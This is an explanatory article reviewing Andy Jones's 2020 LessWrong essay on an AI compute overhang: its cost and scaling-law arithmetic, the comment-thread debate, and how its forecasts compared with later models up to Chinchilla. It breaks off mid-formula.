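# Andy Jones's 2020 post "Are we in an AI overhang?" and how its predictions turned out

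## What Jones argued in July 2020

*Are we in an AI overhang?* is a short essay that Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, posted on 27 July 2020 to LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published its work on GPT-3, then the largest language model of its type. Jones argued that big technology companies could already afford models far larger than GPT-3, and that they would probably start work on one a hundred times larger within months. The next day, Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) reproduced the essay's opening for a general technology audience. In 2021 Jones withdrew his prediction about timing but maintained that companies could afford much larger models.

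### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its parameters, to improve these predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model that used all of its parameters on every token. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

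GPT-3 differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mainly in size, but its behaviour had changed too. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often manage with a description of the task and a few examples typed in before the question. Prompted this way, it answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and beat models that had been specially trained for the test and also had to answer from memory. People trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. It did badly on some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Jones called it the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value".

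The essay's arithmetic is based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Brown and colleagues counted about six operations per parameter per token, with two for the network's prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four for correcting the parameters afterwards. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, this comes to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers often express such large totals in PFLOPS-days. One PFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. Jones's "100x" and "1000x" make most sense as multiples of GPT-3's total, about 3.1 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

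Why would anyone expect a bigger model to be a better one? The best evidence came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss of each, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along smooth curves as the models, the data and the compute grew. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The one for compute is

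L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in PFLOPS-days, on the assumption that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. The small exponent means steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by about 29%. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts the gain from doubling the model or the dataset at only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that a smooth improvement in loss could still hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

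GPT-3 was in effect a test of that law, and the curve continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. This encouraged people who held the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally capable mainly by getting larger and seeing more data. Jones's essay relies on that hypothesis more than it argues for it. Brown and colleagues, who made GPT-3, were more cautious and thought that scaling up pure text prediction would probably "hit limits" and need to be combined with another method, such as learning from human feedback.

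### The overhang

Jones was responding to another LessWrong post, "Developmental Stages of GPTs", which a user called orthonormal had published the evening before. In it, orthonormal offered the small reassurance that "it at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". A hardware overhang usually means a stock of cheap computing power that nobody is yet using for advanced AI. The danger is that capability could leap once somebody finds the right method, because the machines to run it already exist.

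Jones thought a sudden leap in AI capability was still to come. The essay defines an overhang as a situation in which people could have built transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody realised it was possible. When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. "Transformative" usually means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Jones claimed only that in 2020 it was already possible to build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, which is weaker than the definition requires. Jones left open until the end of the essay whether such a system would be transformative.

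In the same paragraph, Jones predicted that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times its size at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". This prediction rests on two claims, and either could be wrong without the other. The first is that the companies had the money and the hardware. The second is that their executives would see GPT-3 as a reason to spend the money soon.

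Jones gave no number of months, but a 100x project within a year or so of GPT-3 would have outpaced the already rapid growth in training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) had found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012. (Jones quoted 3.5 months and attributed most of the growth to rising investment.) At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under two years. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

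### What the companies could spend

Jones's argument for the first claim starts with the cost of GPT-3. Jones took an existing estimate of $5m for compute and guessed that labour added perhaps another $10m, based on the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI. The version on Slashdot adds "on the outside" to the labour figure, so Jones seems to have meant it as a maximum.

The $5m figure for training GPT-3 probably comes from Chuan Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), written for the cloud-computing company Lambda. Li assumed that a V100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, performs 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need 355 years to train the model, which would cost $4.6m at Lambda's rate of $1.50 an hour. This estimate covers chip rental for a single successful run and excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments.

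Jones compared this with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Each spent about $20bn a year on research and development and about $20bn on capital goods such as buildings and machines. The three companies' combined total was about $120bn, which Jones rounded down to $100bn. Jones called spending $1bn or more to scale GPT-3 up by 100x "entirely plausible right now". A billion dollars is 1% of the rounded total and 2.5% of one company's spending. It is also a generous budget for a 100x increase, since a hundred times the $5m compute cost is $500m and labour costs need not grow in proportion to compute.

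Jones also had a precedent. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, was raising money in rounds of $2bn for a technology much further from market. This is decent evidence that investors will put up such sums for AI, but weaker evidence that they would do so for a language model, and the essay offers little else on that point. Jones wrote that technology executives only had to stop regarding language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start counting the quarters until it made a profit. The second claim rests entirely on that sentence, and nothing in the essay shows that executives were about to change their minds.

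### Two prices for compute

Next Jones asked how much computing a dollar buys, and reached two answers a factor of forty apart.

The high price is based on the V100. Jones assumed that the chip cost $10,000, ran at 30 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second), and was written off over one year. In that year it delivers about 11 PFLOPS-days (0.03 PFLOPS × 365 days). Dividing $10,000 by 11 gives a little over $900 per PFLOPS-day, which Jones rounded to $1,000.

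For the low price, Jones switched to the RTX 2080 Ti, a $1,000 gaming graphics card. Jones credited it with 125 TFLOPS from its tensor cores, circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic that neural networks depend on. At that rate, the card delivers about 46 PFLOPS-days in a year, at about $22 each. Jones gave the price as $25 and noted that this roughly agreed with estimates from AI Impacts, a research group that tracks hardware prices. The cheapest hardware in AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) cost $0.03 per billion operations a second in late 2017, which comes to about $27 per PFLOPS-day if the owner writes it off over three years.

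Most of the gap between the two prices comes from the price of the chip. The V100 also has tensor cores, which Li says deliver 112 TFLOPS, and counting them brings its cost down to about $245 per PFLOPS-day. Jones blamed the remaining factor of ten or so on Nvidia's "monopolistic cloud contracts", which kept data centres paying far more than gamers for similar chips.

Both figures are rough estimates of what a company would have paid. They leave out electricity, networking and buildings, and assume that every chip runs at its quoted speed all year. Li doubted that tensor cores would come close to their peak speed in practice, and expected a speed-up of at most four times where the specifications implied eight. Writing off the chips over one year, on the other hand, overstates the cost, because they last longer than that. Jones treated $25 as a lower bound, and suspected that other bottlenecks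 kept anyone from reaching it, "or GPT-3 would've happened much sooner".

Later in the essay, Jones makes a small arithmetic error by equating a 1,000x model with 1 ZFLOPS-day of compute and a cost of $1bn. A ZFLOPS-day is a million PFLOPS-days, which does cost $1bn at $1,000 each. But GPT-3 took 3,640 PFLOPS-days, so a ZFLOPS-day is only about 275 times GPT-3's compute. Jones had in effect rounded GPT-3's compute down to 1,000 PFLOPS-days. The table gives the cost of each run at both prices.

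| Training run | PFLOPS-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6m | $91,000 |
| 100x | 364,000 | $364m | $9.1m |
| 1 ZFLOPS-day (about 275x) | 1,000,000 | $1bn | $25m |
| 1,000x | 3,640,000 | $3.6bn | $91m |

The slip does little damage to the argument and matters far less than the difference between the two price columns. A true 1,000x run at the high price would have cost about 9% of one company's yearly spending on research and capital goods, which is a lot for a single experiment but still possible. A 100x run, the size Jones actually predicted, would have cost less than 1%.

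### Seven other constraints

Something other than money might have held the companies back, so Jones considered seven other possible constraints. The first is the hardest to reconcile with the essay's argument.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their scaling laws could not hold forever. If a developer spends compute most efficiently, the dataset grows slowly, roughly as the 0.27 power of compute. A separate law sets the lowest loss that a dataset of a given size allows. The two curves cross at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days and a trillion parameters, beyond which the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allows. That point might be where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

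The estimated limit of 10,000 PFLOPS-days is less than three times GPT-3's compute, and at Jones's higher price it costs $10m. Jones conceded that this was "a long way short of the amount of cash on the table". The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the top of that range is about 27 times GPT-3's compute, well below 100x. Jones suggested that the limit might apply only to the short passages of 1,024 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, then added, "More likely I'm misunderstanding something." The essay leaves the objection unresolved, and several readers took it up in the comments.

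Jones's next worry was sequence length. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words. The standard design compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons, and a passage the length of a novel was out of reach. Jones thought there were plenty of plausible ways around this limit, though perhaps none that would arrive within months. Jones also complained that the way GPT-3 splits words into tokens "cripples it on many tasks".

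Jones was much more confident about data. If the dataset grows as the square root of compute, as Jones assumed, a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 32 times its 300 billion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion. The world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words, and books are a small part of what people now write. Jones would have been "surprised if this was binding". The square root comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who gave an exponent of 0.54 for the data needed to keep a model from overfitting (learning quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text). This was the more demanding of their two rules. The other, for using compute most efficiently, has an exponent of 0.27 and would require only about 2 trillion tokens.

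Connecting the hardware was another possible obstacle, because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results. Jones wrote that connecting 500 V100s is one challenge while connecting 500,000 "is another entirely". Jones did not know enough about distributed training to say whether this objection was sensible or silly, but thought it might be serious. Engineers could probably design algorithms to work around the problem, though testing them might again take longer than months.

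Jones also saw a related problem with chip supply. He estimated that GPT-3 took about 500 chip-years, or $5m worth of V100s running for a year, which he put at 1% of the quarterly sales of Nvidia's data-centre business. (Jones's own speed for the V100 gives about 330 chip-years, and Li's figure was 355.) At that rate, a single 100x project would need a full quarter's sales, and several companies trying at once could exhaust the supply. Nvidia could raise production, but was unlikely to do so within months.

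Jones said that the obstacles of sequence length, networking and chip supply might each take longer than months to overcome. Each remark is reasonable, but together they are hard to reconcile with the speed of the change he forecast, which was the most striking feature of his forecast.

The last two constraints are commercial. If many companies build large language models, competition drives the profit from each towards zero, and companies that expect little profit will hesitate to spend $1bn. Jones called this commoditization and contrasted the business with pharmaceuticals, where patents protect the firm that paid for the research, a protection that trained models lacked. Jones doubted that this would matter while there were so many "legacy, human-driven systems to replace", but thought it might matter more in the long run.

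The other commercial worry was the cost of inference, which means running a finished model to produce output. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh of electricity, which costs a few cents. Jones guessed that the hardware costs five times as much as the power, which gives about 500 pages to the dollar. At 1,000 times that cost, a page would be $2. That would make casual experiments harder, but it was "still very cheap" beside a human writer, and Jones did not expect it to hold anyone back. The estimate is probably too high, even given its own assumptions. The cost of running a model rises with its number of parameters, and under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a 1,000x budget calls for only about 155 times as many parameters. At that size, a page would cost around 30 cents.

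### Beyond 1,000x

Jones's argument up to this point is about budgets. The next part, which he introduced as "straight-up theorycrafting", depends on whether a model at 1,000x would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work.

Jones thought it plausible that it would. In that case, ordinary markets would keep investing until the largest models cost a substantial share of the world's output. Spending per model could in theory rise by another factor of 1,000, from $1bn to $1tn. Jones did not believe existing markets could invest that much, and expected commoditization to stop them first. But transformative AI might make $100tn companies possible, or governments might take over. Public spending had reached that scale before, when the Apollo programme took a share of American output equivalent to about $1tn in 2020.

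Jones also considered a more extreme case, in which the 1,000x model can design better algorithms and hardware. All of Jones's calculations hold algorithmic efficiency fixed, so reaching a given level of performance always takes the same amount of compute. A model that improved its own methods would get more performance from each dollar, and progress would no longer depend on budgets alone. For this case Jones pointed to the "slow takeoff" described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is slow only in a relative sense, since the world economy had recently been taking more than twenty years to double.

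Jones also described a slower scenario, in which performance might stop improving or the 1,000x model might be unable to compete with people in most work. Investors would then have no reason to fund another thousandfold increase, and Jones expected progress to fall back to the pace of Moore's law in the 2010s. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about twenty years. Jones hoped for this outcome, in which people could "rest safe in the arms of something that's merely HyperGoogle".

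## How readers answered in the comments

Readers challenged the essay in a long comment thread on LessWrong, and some were still returning to it two years later. The best-known exchange was about Jones's least supported claim, that GPT-3 would lead executives to spend.

### Why Google had not already done it

One reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* found it odd that Google and DeepMind, an AI lab under the same parent company, had left building models like GPT-3 to OpenAI. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and GPT-2 had already caused a public commotion. The reader suggested that the labs might have trained such a model and kept quiet, since anyone close to artificial general intelligence (a system roughly as capable as people across most mental work) would have commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. Alternatively, engineers might have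 to train a model with 100 billion parameters before they could learn to train one with a trillion.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about deep learning, gave a simpler answer. As far as Gwern could tell, neither Google Brain nor DeepMind had a secret model, because neither believed the scaling hypothesis in the way that Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. In Gwern's view, Google Brain, Google's in-house lab, was too practical for expensive speculation. It had built GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters that uses only a small share of them on each token, but mostly because Google Translate might use something like it. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by reproducing the brain module by module, and thought that researchers still had to invent most of the modules. It would spend heavily on a proven design, as it did with the game-playing system AlphaZero,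 but would never risk the company's future on one.

OpenAI had far fewer staff than DeepMind and no parent company with Google's income. It could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it gave up little by betting on scale. Gwern thought competitors could copy the bet fairly easily and for trivial sums, and lacked only "the courage of their convictions".

Gwern expanded the comment in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which labels DeepMind's position the "weak scaling hypothesis". The essay also includes a progress check dated 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3. No other lab had published a model near GPT-3's size, and none had passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. (Gwern was counting only models that use all their parameters on every token, which rules out GShard.)

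Gwern agreed with Jones that the money was available, but this account of the labs counts against Jones's forecast. If disbelief was the obstacle, large budgets would not produce a 100x project within months. Gwern reached the same conclusion, and thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In a note dated October 2025, Gwern conceded that GPT-3 had "roughly" started one.

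Other readers explained the delay without appealing to beliefs about AI. One wrote that an executive could easily look at GPT-3 and ask why a competitor had it first. Another replied that this thought is not much evidence that the company will act, because anyone in the car industry could have concluded at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, yet the established manufacturers had been very slow to switch.

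Another reader was unsure what Google would do with GPT-3, and pointed out that someone with the authority to spend $15m would have to believe there was a large market for it. The most concrete suggestion was to use it in search and advertising. GPT-3 could turn web pages and adverts into numerical summaries of their meaning, and at Google's scale a small improvement in those summaries might be worth billions. But Google already used BERT, a smaller language model of its own, in search, so the gain would have been only GPT-3's improvement over BERT.

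A reader asked whether there was a better than 30% chance that Google was right to wait for the next five years or so. The reader suggested that scaling up the algorithms of 1997 would have improved them without making them useful, and that the same might be true of those of 2020. Jones accepted the 30%, but replied that a company would still be mad not to spend a billion on a 70% chance of being first to market with a "world-changing trillion-dollar technology".

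On those numbers the bet is worth $700bn and costs $1bn. But that is true only if the first company keeps the whole trillion, and Jones had warned in the essay that competition might drive profits towards zero. If the winner kept only 1%, the bet would be worth $7bn. That still justifies spending $1bn on a 100x model, but it would not cover the reader's case, in which training costs $20bn and rivals soon catch up. Jones's reply is therefore much less convincing for far more expensive models.

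In 2022 a reader asked Gwern how the labs' attitudes had changed. Gwern replied that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling". DeepMind had done so fairly quickly, judging by when it seemed to have started its language model Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Gwern now thought management was the larger obstacle, since neither lab seemed able to release products and researchers kept leaving for startups.

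Facebook's lab, FAIR, was more puzzling. The company was buying large amounts of hardware, and FAIR's most interesting work depended on scale, yet its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at scaling. Gwern guessed that FAIR was reluctantly adopting it because the lab could not otherwise get results worth publishing.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Gwern later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction, because the success of ChatGPT frightened those companies into allowing it.

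The labs' shift fits Gwern's view that a lack of belief in scaling had held them back, since they began to scale once the results were hard to dismiss. It fits less well with the 2020 claim that they were too "hidebound" to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so Gwern's October 2020 count of published models may also have poorly reflected what the labs were already planning.

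### Whether GPT-3 was already near the limit

Another reader took up the objection that Jones had left open, that GPT-3 was already close to the 10,000 PFLOPS-days at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down. The reader accepted that somebody could train a radically larger GPT, but argued that data would be the binding limit and that more computing power would not remove it. The reader credited this argument to a blogger called nostalgebraist.

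The limit comes from a conflict between two of the fitted rules. Under the most efficient use of compute, a tenfold increase in compute goes mostly into a model about five times larger, while the amount of text only about doubles. But to keep overfitting under control, the text would have to grow about 3.5 times. The shortfall widens with every tenfold step, until the lack of text holds the model back. In symbols,

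D = 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

where C is the training compute in PFLOPS-days, D is the number of tokens that an efficient run reads, and L is the lowest loss that so many tokens allow. As compute grows, this lower limit falls only about half as fast as the loss that the compute law predicts, which is why the two curves cross. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. Gwern estimated GPT-3's loss at 1.73, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

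However, the position of the crossing is very uncertain. Both curves are shallow and meet at a narrow angle, so a slight change in either exponent moves the crossing a long way. Using the published, rounded constants in the formulas gives a crossing near 110,000 PFLOPS-days. That is about 30 times GPT-3's compute, while the stated figure is less than three times. The difference is about as large as the tenfold margin of error that Kaplan and colleagues allowed.

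Jones returned to the essay's suggestion that the limit applied only to short passages, which he instinctively favoured over a limit in language itself. If the suggestion was right, a model that read longer passages would have more to learn. He was uneasy that nobody else had mentioned this, but became more confident after a few days without a correction, though that is thin evidence. Another comment pointed to an appendix in which Kaplan and colleagues compared models of equal size. A model that could see only eight tokens predicted those first eight better than a model that could see 1,024. Long passages therefore use up some of a model's capacity, an effect that the main scaling laws ignore. But the appendix also shows that tokens keep getting easier to predict as more text comes before them, which supports Jones's reading.

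Gwern thought the crossing point was too uncertain to support the objection. It could be anywhere from 10^4 to 10^6 PFLOPS-days, and the higher values were more likely because GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve. GPT-3 also processed passages twice as long as those in the experiments, which had probably pushed the crossing point higher. Gwern concluded that the crossing point might lie beyond the 100x to 1,000x range that Jones was discussing.

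Gwern's numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The top of the range, 10^6 PFLOPS-days, is about 275 times GPT-3's compute, which would leave room for a 100x model but not a 1,000x one. Gwern still showed that the objection could not rule out the project Jones had predicted.

Neither of them pointed out that if a shortage of text was the problem, and Jones was right that text was plentiful, developers could train on more of it than the efficient recipe called for. That now looks like the most useful reply, and DeepMind's researchers recommended roughly that in 2022, when they revised the scaling law.

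### Whether the hardware would allow it

Some readers questioned Jones's cost estimate. One objected that $5m pays for a single training run, but researchers usually train a model many times to find good settings. A reply said OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once. OpenAI had found that some test questions had leaked into the training data, but decided against a second run because of the cost. Scaling laws make a single attempt less risky, since cheap runs on small models indicate how the large one will perform.

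Another reader responded to Jones's worry about connecting 500,000 chips. The reader suggested that a company unable to link enough of them to train one enormous network could train a hundred ordinary ones and combine their answers. The reader admitted that this might not work as well as one larger model, but thought it a decent use for chips that would otherwise add nothing.

The longest hardware discussion began with a remark about "a world where Moore's law is dead". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, and many people in the industry believed that it was ending. One commenter replied that it was not dead and linked to a spreadsheet. The commenter argued that Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, could still move through four generations of smaller transistors, fitting more than ten times as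 many into the same area. With stacked memory and optical connections, a few hundred such wafers could "easily train quadrillion parameter models". The commenter added that most promising technologies fail, so nobody should count on any particular one.

A reader offered $500 for a full-length version, and the commenter published one in late 2021. It showed that transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, with little deviation. An industry roadmap projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028. By then, chips could be about 20 times denser than Nvidia's latest, and manufacturers could next stack layers of transistors. DRAM, the standard working memory, was the weak point because its price and capacity had stagnated since about 2010.

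Readers of the longer post raised energy as a further limit. One gave a 65% chance that chips would do ten times as much work per unit of energy by 2028, and only a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. The author agreed that energy might eventually become the main cost of computing, but noted that it was still much cheaper than chips and that companies could always buy more.

Moore's law is too slow to have saved a forecast measured in months. At one doubling every 2.5 years, a hundredfold gain takes more than 16 years. It matters more to the later part of Jones's essay, about what happens once companies have spent all they can. The longer post's author conceded that hardware would probably improve by less over the decade than spending might grow. The main uncertainty was still how much companies would choose to spend.

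### Cheap copies of an expensive model

Jones had dismissed the cost of running a model as a possible constraint. Gwern thought low running costs were alarming in themselves. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train but only pennies to run, a gap Gwern called the "neural net overhang". Anyone with enough hardware to create a powerful network can use the same hardware to run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

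Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the compute that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could generate about 900 billion tokens, or more than a billion pages. Real hardware would produce fewer, because chips run less efficiently when generating one token at a time.

Another commenter compared GPT-3's power use to that of a car's air conditioner, which draws about 3 kW, enough for GPT-3 to write about 700 pages an hour. The chips would cost far more than the electricity, though, and in a private car they would sit idle most of the day.

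Jones used "overhang" to mean a powerful system that people could already build but had not, whereas Gwern meant the spare capacity that appears once they have built it. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog later noted that Gwern's usage had become less common but that what it described still mattered. A single training run could produce a capability that nobody had before, and anyone with the model's parameters could then run many copies.

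One reader found the gap between training and running costs reassuring. If training is so slow and expensive, an AI cannot quickly retrain itself, and so it cannot "go FOOM", which is forum slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement. "But it can," Gwern replied. GPT-3 could already pick up new tasks from its prompt, with no retraining at all. Gwern also listed what becomes possible as soon as a large model is finished:

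- Its owner can run thousands of copies in parallel, or adapt the model to related tasks for a small fraction of the original training cost.
- Engineers can distil it, which means training a much smaller model to imitate it, sometimes at a hundredth of the size or running cost.
- A system like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plays far better if it spends the training hardware on searching more moves ahead.
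- The next model costs less because its makers have learned from the first. Gwern recalled that OpenAI's second full training run for its Dota 2 system, which plays a team video game, had cost about a fifth as much.

These are real advantages, but most of them do not answer the objection. Copies, adaptation and distillation let a model do more work, or the same work more cheaply, without making the underlying model more capable. Search improves results mainly where a program can test its options, as in a board game. Cheaper successors come closest to what the reader had in mind, but they still need another training run. Gwern showed that a new model's impact could grow very quickly after training, which is a serious concern but is not runaway self-improvement.

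The dispute over running costs came up again under a later LessWrong post, *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*. One commenter argued that the surest way to get a small, fast, cheap model is to build a big, slow, expensive one first. OpenAI's customers were already doing something similar by working out a prompt on the full GPT-3 and then moving it to the smallest version that could handle the job, which might have fewer than a billion parameters. They could also train a small model on examples written by the large one.

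### Whether to publicise the argument

If Jones and Gwern were right, publicizing their argument might be dangerous. One reader offered to share the discussion on Reddit and Hacker News. Another objected that Gwern's comment was "essentially a persuasive essay" for competing with OpenAI, which the objector considered more altruistic than most AI labs. The reply that executives could easily have the same idea themselves partly answered this objection. OpenAI had just given outside developers access to GPT-3, which advertised the model's abilities far more effectively than a forum comment could.

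A LessWrong moderator curated the post, which means featuring it and sending it to subscribers. He praised its many small estimates and said that Gwern's comment had helped him understand the field better. He had worried that the post might encourage AI companies to scale up without concern for safety, but after talking to others he decided that it added little risk.

Asked why he had curated the post, the moderator gave several reasons. If there was an overhang, discussing it openly would help people coordinate. Many machine-learning researchers already believed there was one, so keeping one post quiet would hardly reduce their number, while a good write-up could make the view common knowledge. He also thought this post emphasised safety more than its likely replacement would. Finally, curation mainly reached readers who were already concerned about safety, and the post had already reached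 a wider audience through Hacker News.

The last reason is the strongest, since withholding the post at that stage would mostly have kept it from the people best placed to worry about it. The claim about safety is somewhat overstated, because most of the essay is about budgets and chips. The claim that the view was already common is hard to reconcile with the comment the moderator had singled out for praise, in which Gwern wrote that hardly anyone outside OpenAI took scaling seriously enough to act on it. If he was right, a persuasive essay could have made a difference.

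## The missed deadline, 2021 to early 2023

In about April 2021, nine months after Jones posted *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a reader asked in the comments whether Jones had changed his mind about its main prediction. Some new models had many times GPT-3's parameters, the reader wrote, but nobody had announced a project with anything close to 100 times its compute. The reader thought the prediction looked mistaken, though "measured in months" was vague enough to leave some doubt.

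Jones later found the post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions, because reality had "substantially undershot" his fears, though he was not unhappy about this. He thought a 100x model was very unlikely within 18 months, the longest period he thought "measured in months" could cover. He still saw "a substantial chance" that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger than GPT-3 in that time.

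Jones thought his mistake was assuming that most people in the field were reacting to GPT-3 in roughly the same way he was. It had changed his view of AI enormously, but he was an outlier. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it, and executives at Google had much less reason to react that strongly.

Jones still believed in an overhang of orders of magnitude, because AI projects could run on "vastly larger budgets". But he now thought that convincing the people who controlled those budgets was much harder than he had expected. This position is harder to test than the 10x prediction, because an overhang of this sort persists for as long as nobody spends the money.

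### Scoring the 10x prediction

Jones's deadline is ambiguous. He tied the 18 months to the phrase in his original post, which suggests a deadline of late January 2022, counting from July 2020. But "within 18 months" in a comment from April 2021 would normally mean by about October 2022. He also didn't say whether "10x large" referred to parameters or compute.

Compute is a better measure than parameter count, since the reader had asked about compute and it accounts for most of the cost. Parameter counts can also be very misleading. The reader's example of a much larger model was Google's Switch Transformer, published in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3. By parameter count, Google had almost reached 10x three months before Jones predicted it. Like Google's earlier GShard, Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes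 through only a few of many alternative blocks. Training compute depends on the parameters used for each token, and Brown and colleagues allowed for this when they compared models. If a model with 1.6 trillion parameters uses 1% of them at a time, it needs no more compute per token than an ordinary model with 16 billion, which is less than a tenth of what GPT-3 needs.

The table lists the largest training runs of models that use all their parameters on every token, among those companies had disclosed by October 2022. It also includes Chinchilla, a smaller DeepMind model, for comparison. The compute figure for Megatron-Turing NLG is from Epoch AI, and the others are from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of abilities that appear only in larger models.

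| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175bn | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530bn | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280bn | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70bn | 5.6 × 10^23 | 1.8 | about 20 |
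| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540bn | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

If the deadline was January 2022, Jones's prediction clearly failed, because the largest run by then was only 2.7x. If it was October 2022, the prediction narrowly failed, with PaLM at 8x. The first model above 10x in Epoch AI's list is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Jones was right under either deadline that a 100x model was very unlikely. He gave the 10x model only "a substantial chance", without a number, so one miss is only weak evidence about his judgement.

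The prediction was plausible. For the largest training runs to use ten times GPT-3's compute by January 2022, compute had to double about every six months, slightly slower than the average rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Between GPT-3 and PaLM, it doubled about every seven and a half months, which was slower than in later years.

Money does not explain the delay. At Jones's higher price of $1,000 per PFLOPS-day, PaLM's compute would have cost about $29m, and a run with 10 times GPT-3's compute about $36m. Either sum is less than a thousandth of what Google spent each year on research and capital goods. Nor had the industry run into the networking problem that worried Jones. PaLM used 8 times GPT-3's compute, but according to Epoch AI it trained on 6,144 chips, compared with 10,000 for GPT-3 and 4,480 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

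DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, according to its paper on the model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It started the run about four months after Jones's post and finished months before he conceded that he had been wrong, then waited a year to publish. Whether or not GPT-3 prompted the project, at least one big lab was moving on a timescale of months. But DeepMind was building a 1.7x model and Jones had expected 100x, so he misjudged the size of the response at least as much as its speed.

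### Chinchilla and the need for text

Readers of the thread kept measuring progress in parameters. One who had spoken to people who trained large models reported that they were very confident of seeing 100 trillion parameters before the end of the decade, though not within two years. Another thought the trend would reach that number in two to four years. A third quoted Andrew Feldman, the head of the chipmaker Cerebras, who had gathered from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Then someone said that "the new scaling laws" had probably made this way of thinking obsolete.

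The new laws came from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best division in three ways, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, sets out:

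- They kept the size of a model fixed and varied the number of tokens it read.
- They kept the compute fixed and varied the size. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough, so the best size lies somewhere in between.
- They fitted a formula to the results.

The formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

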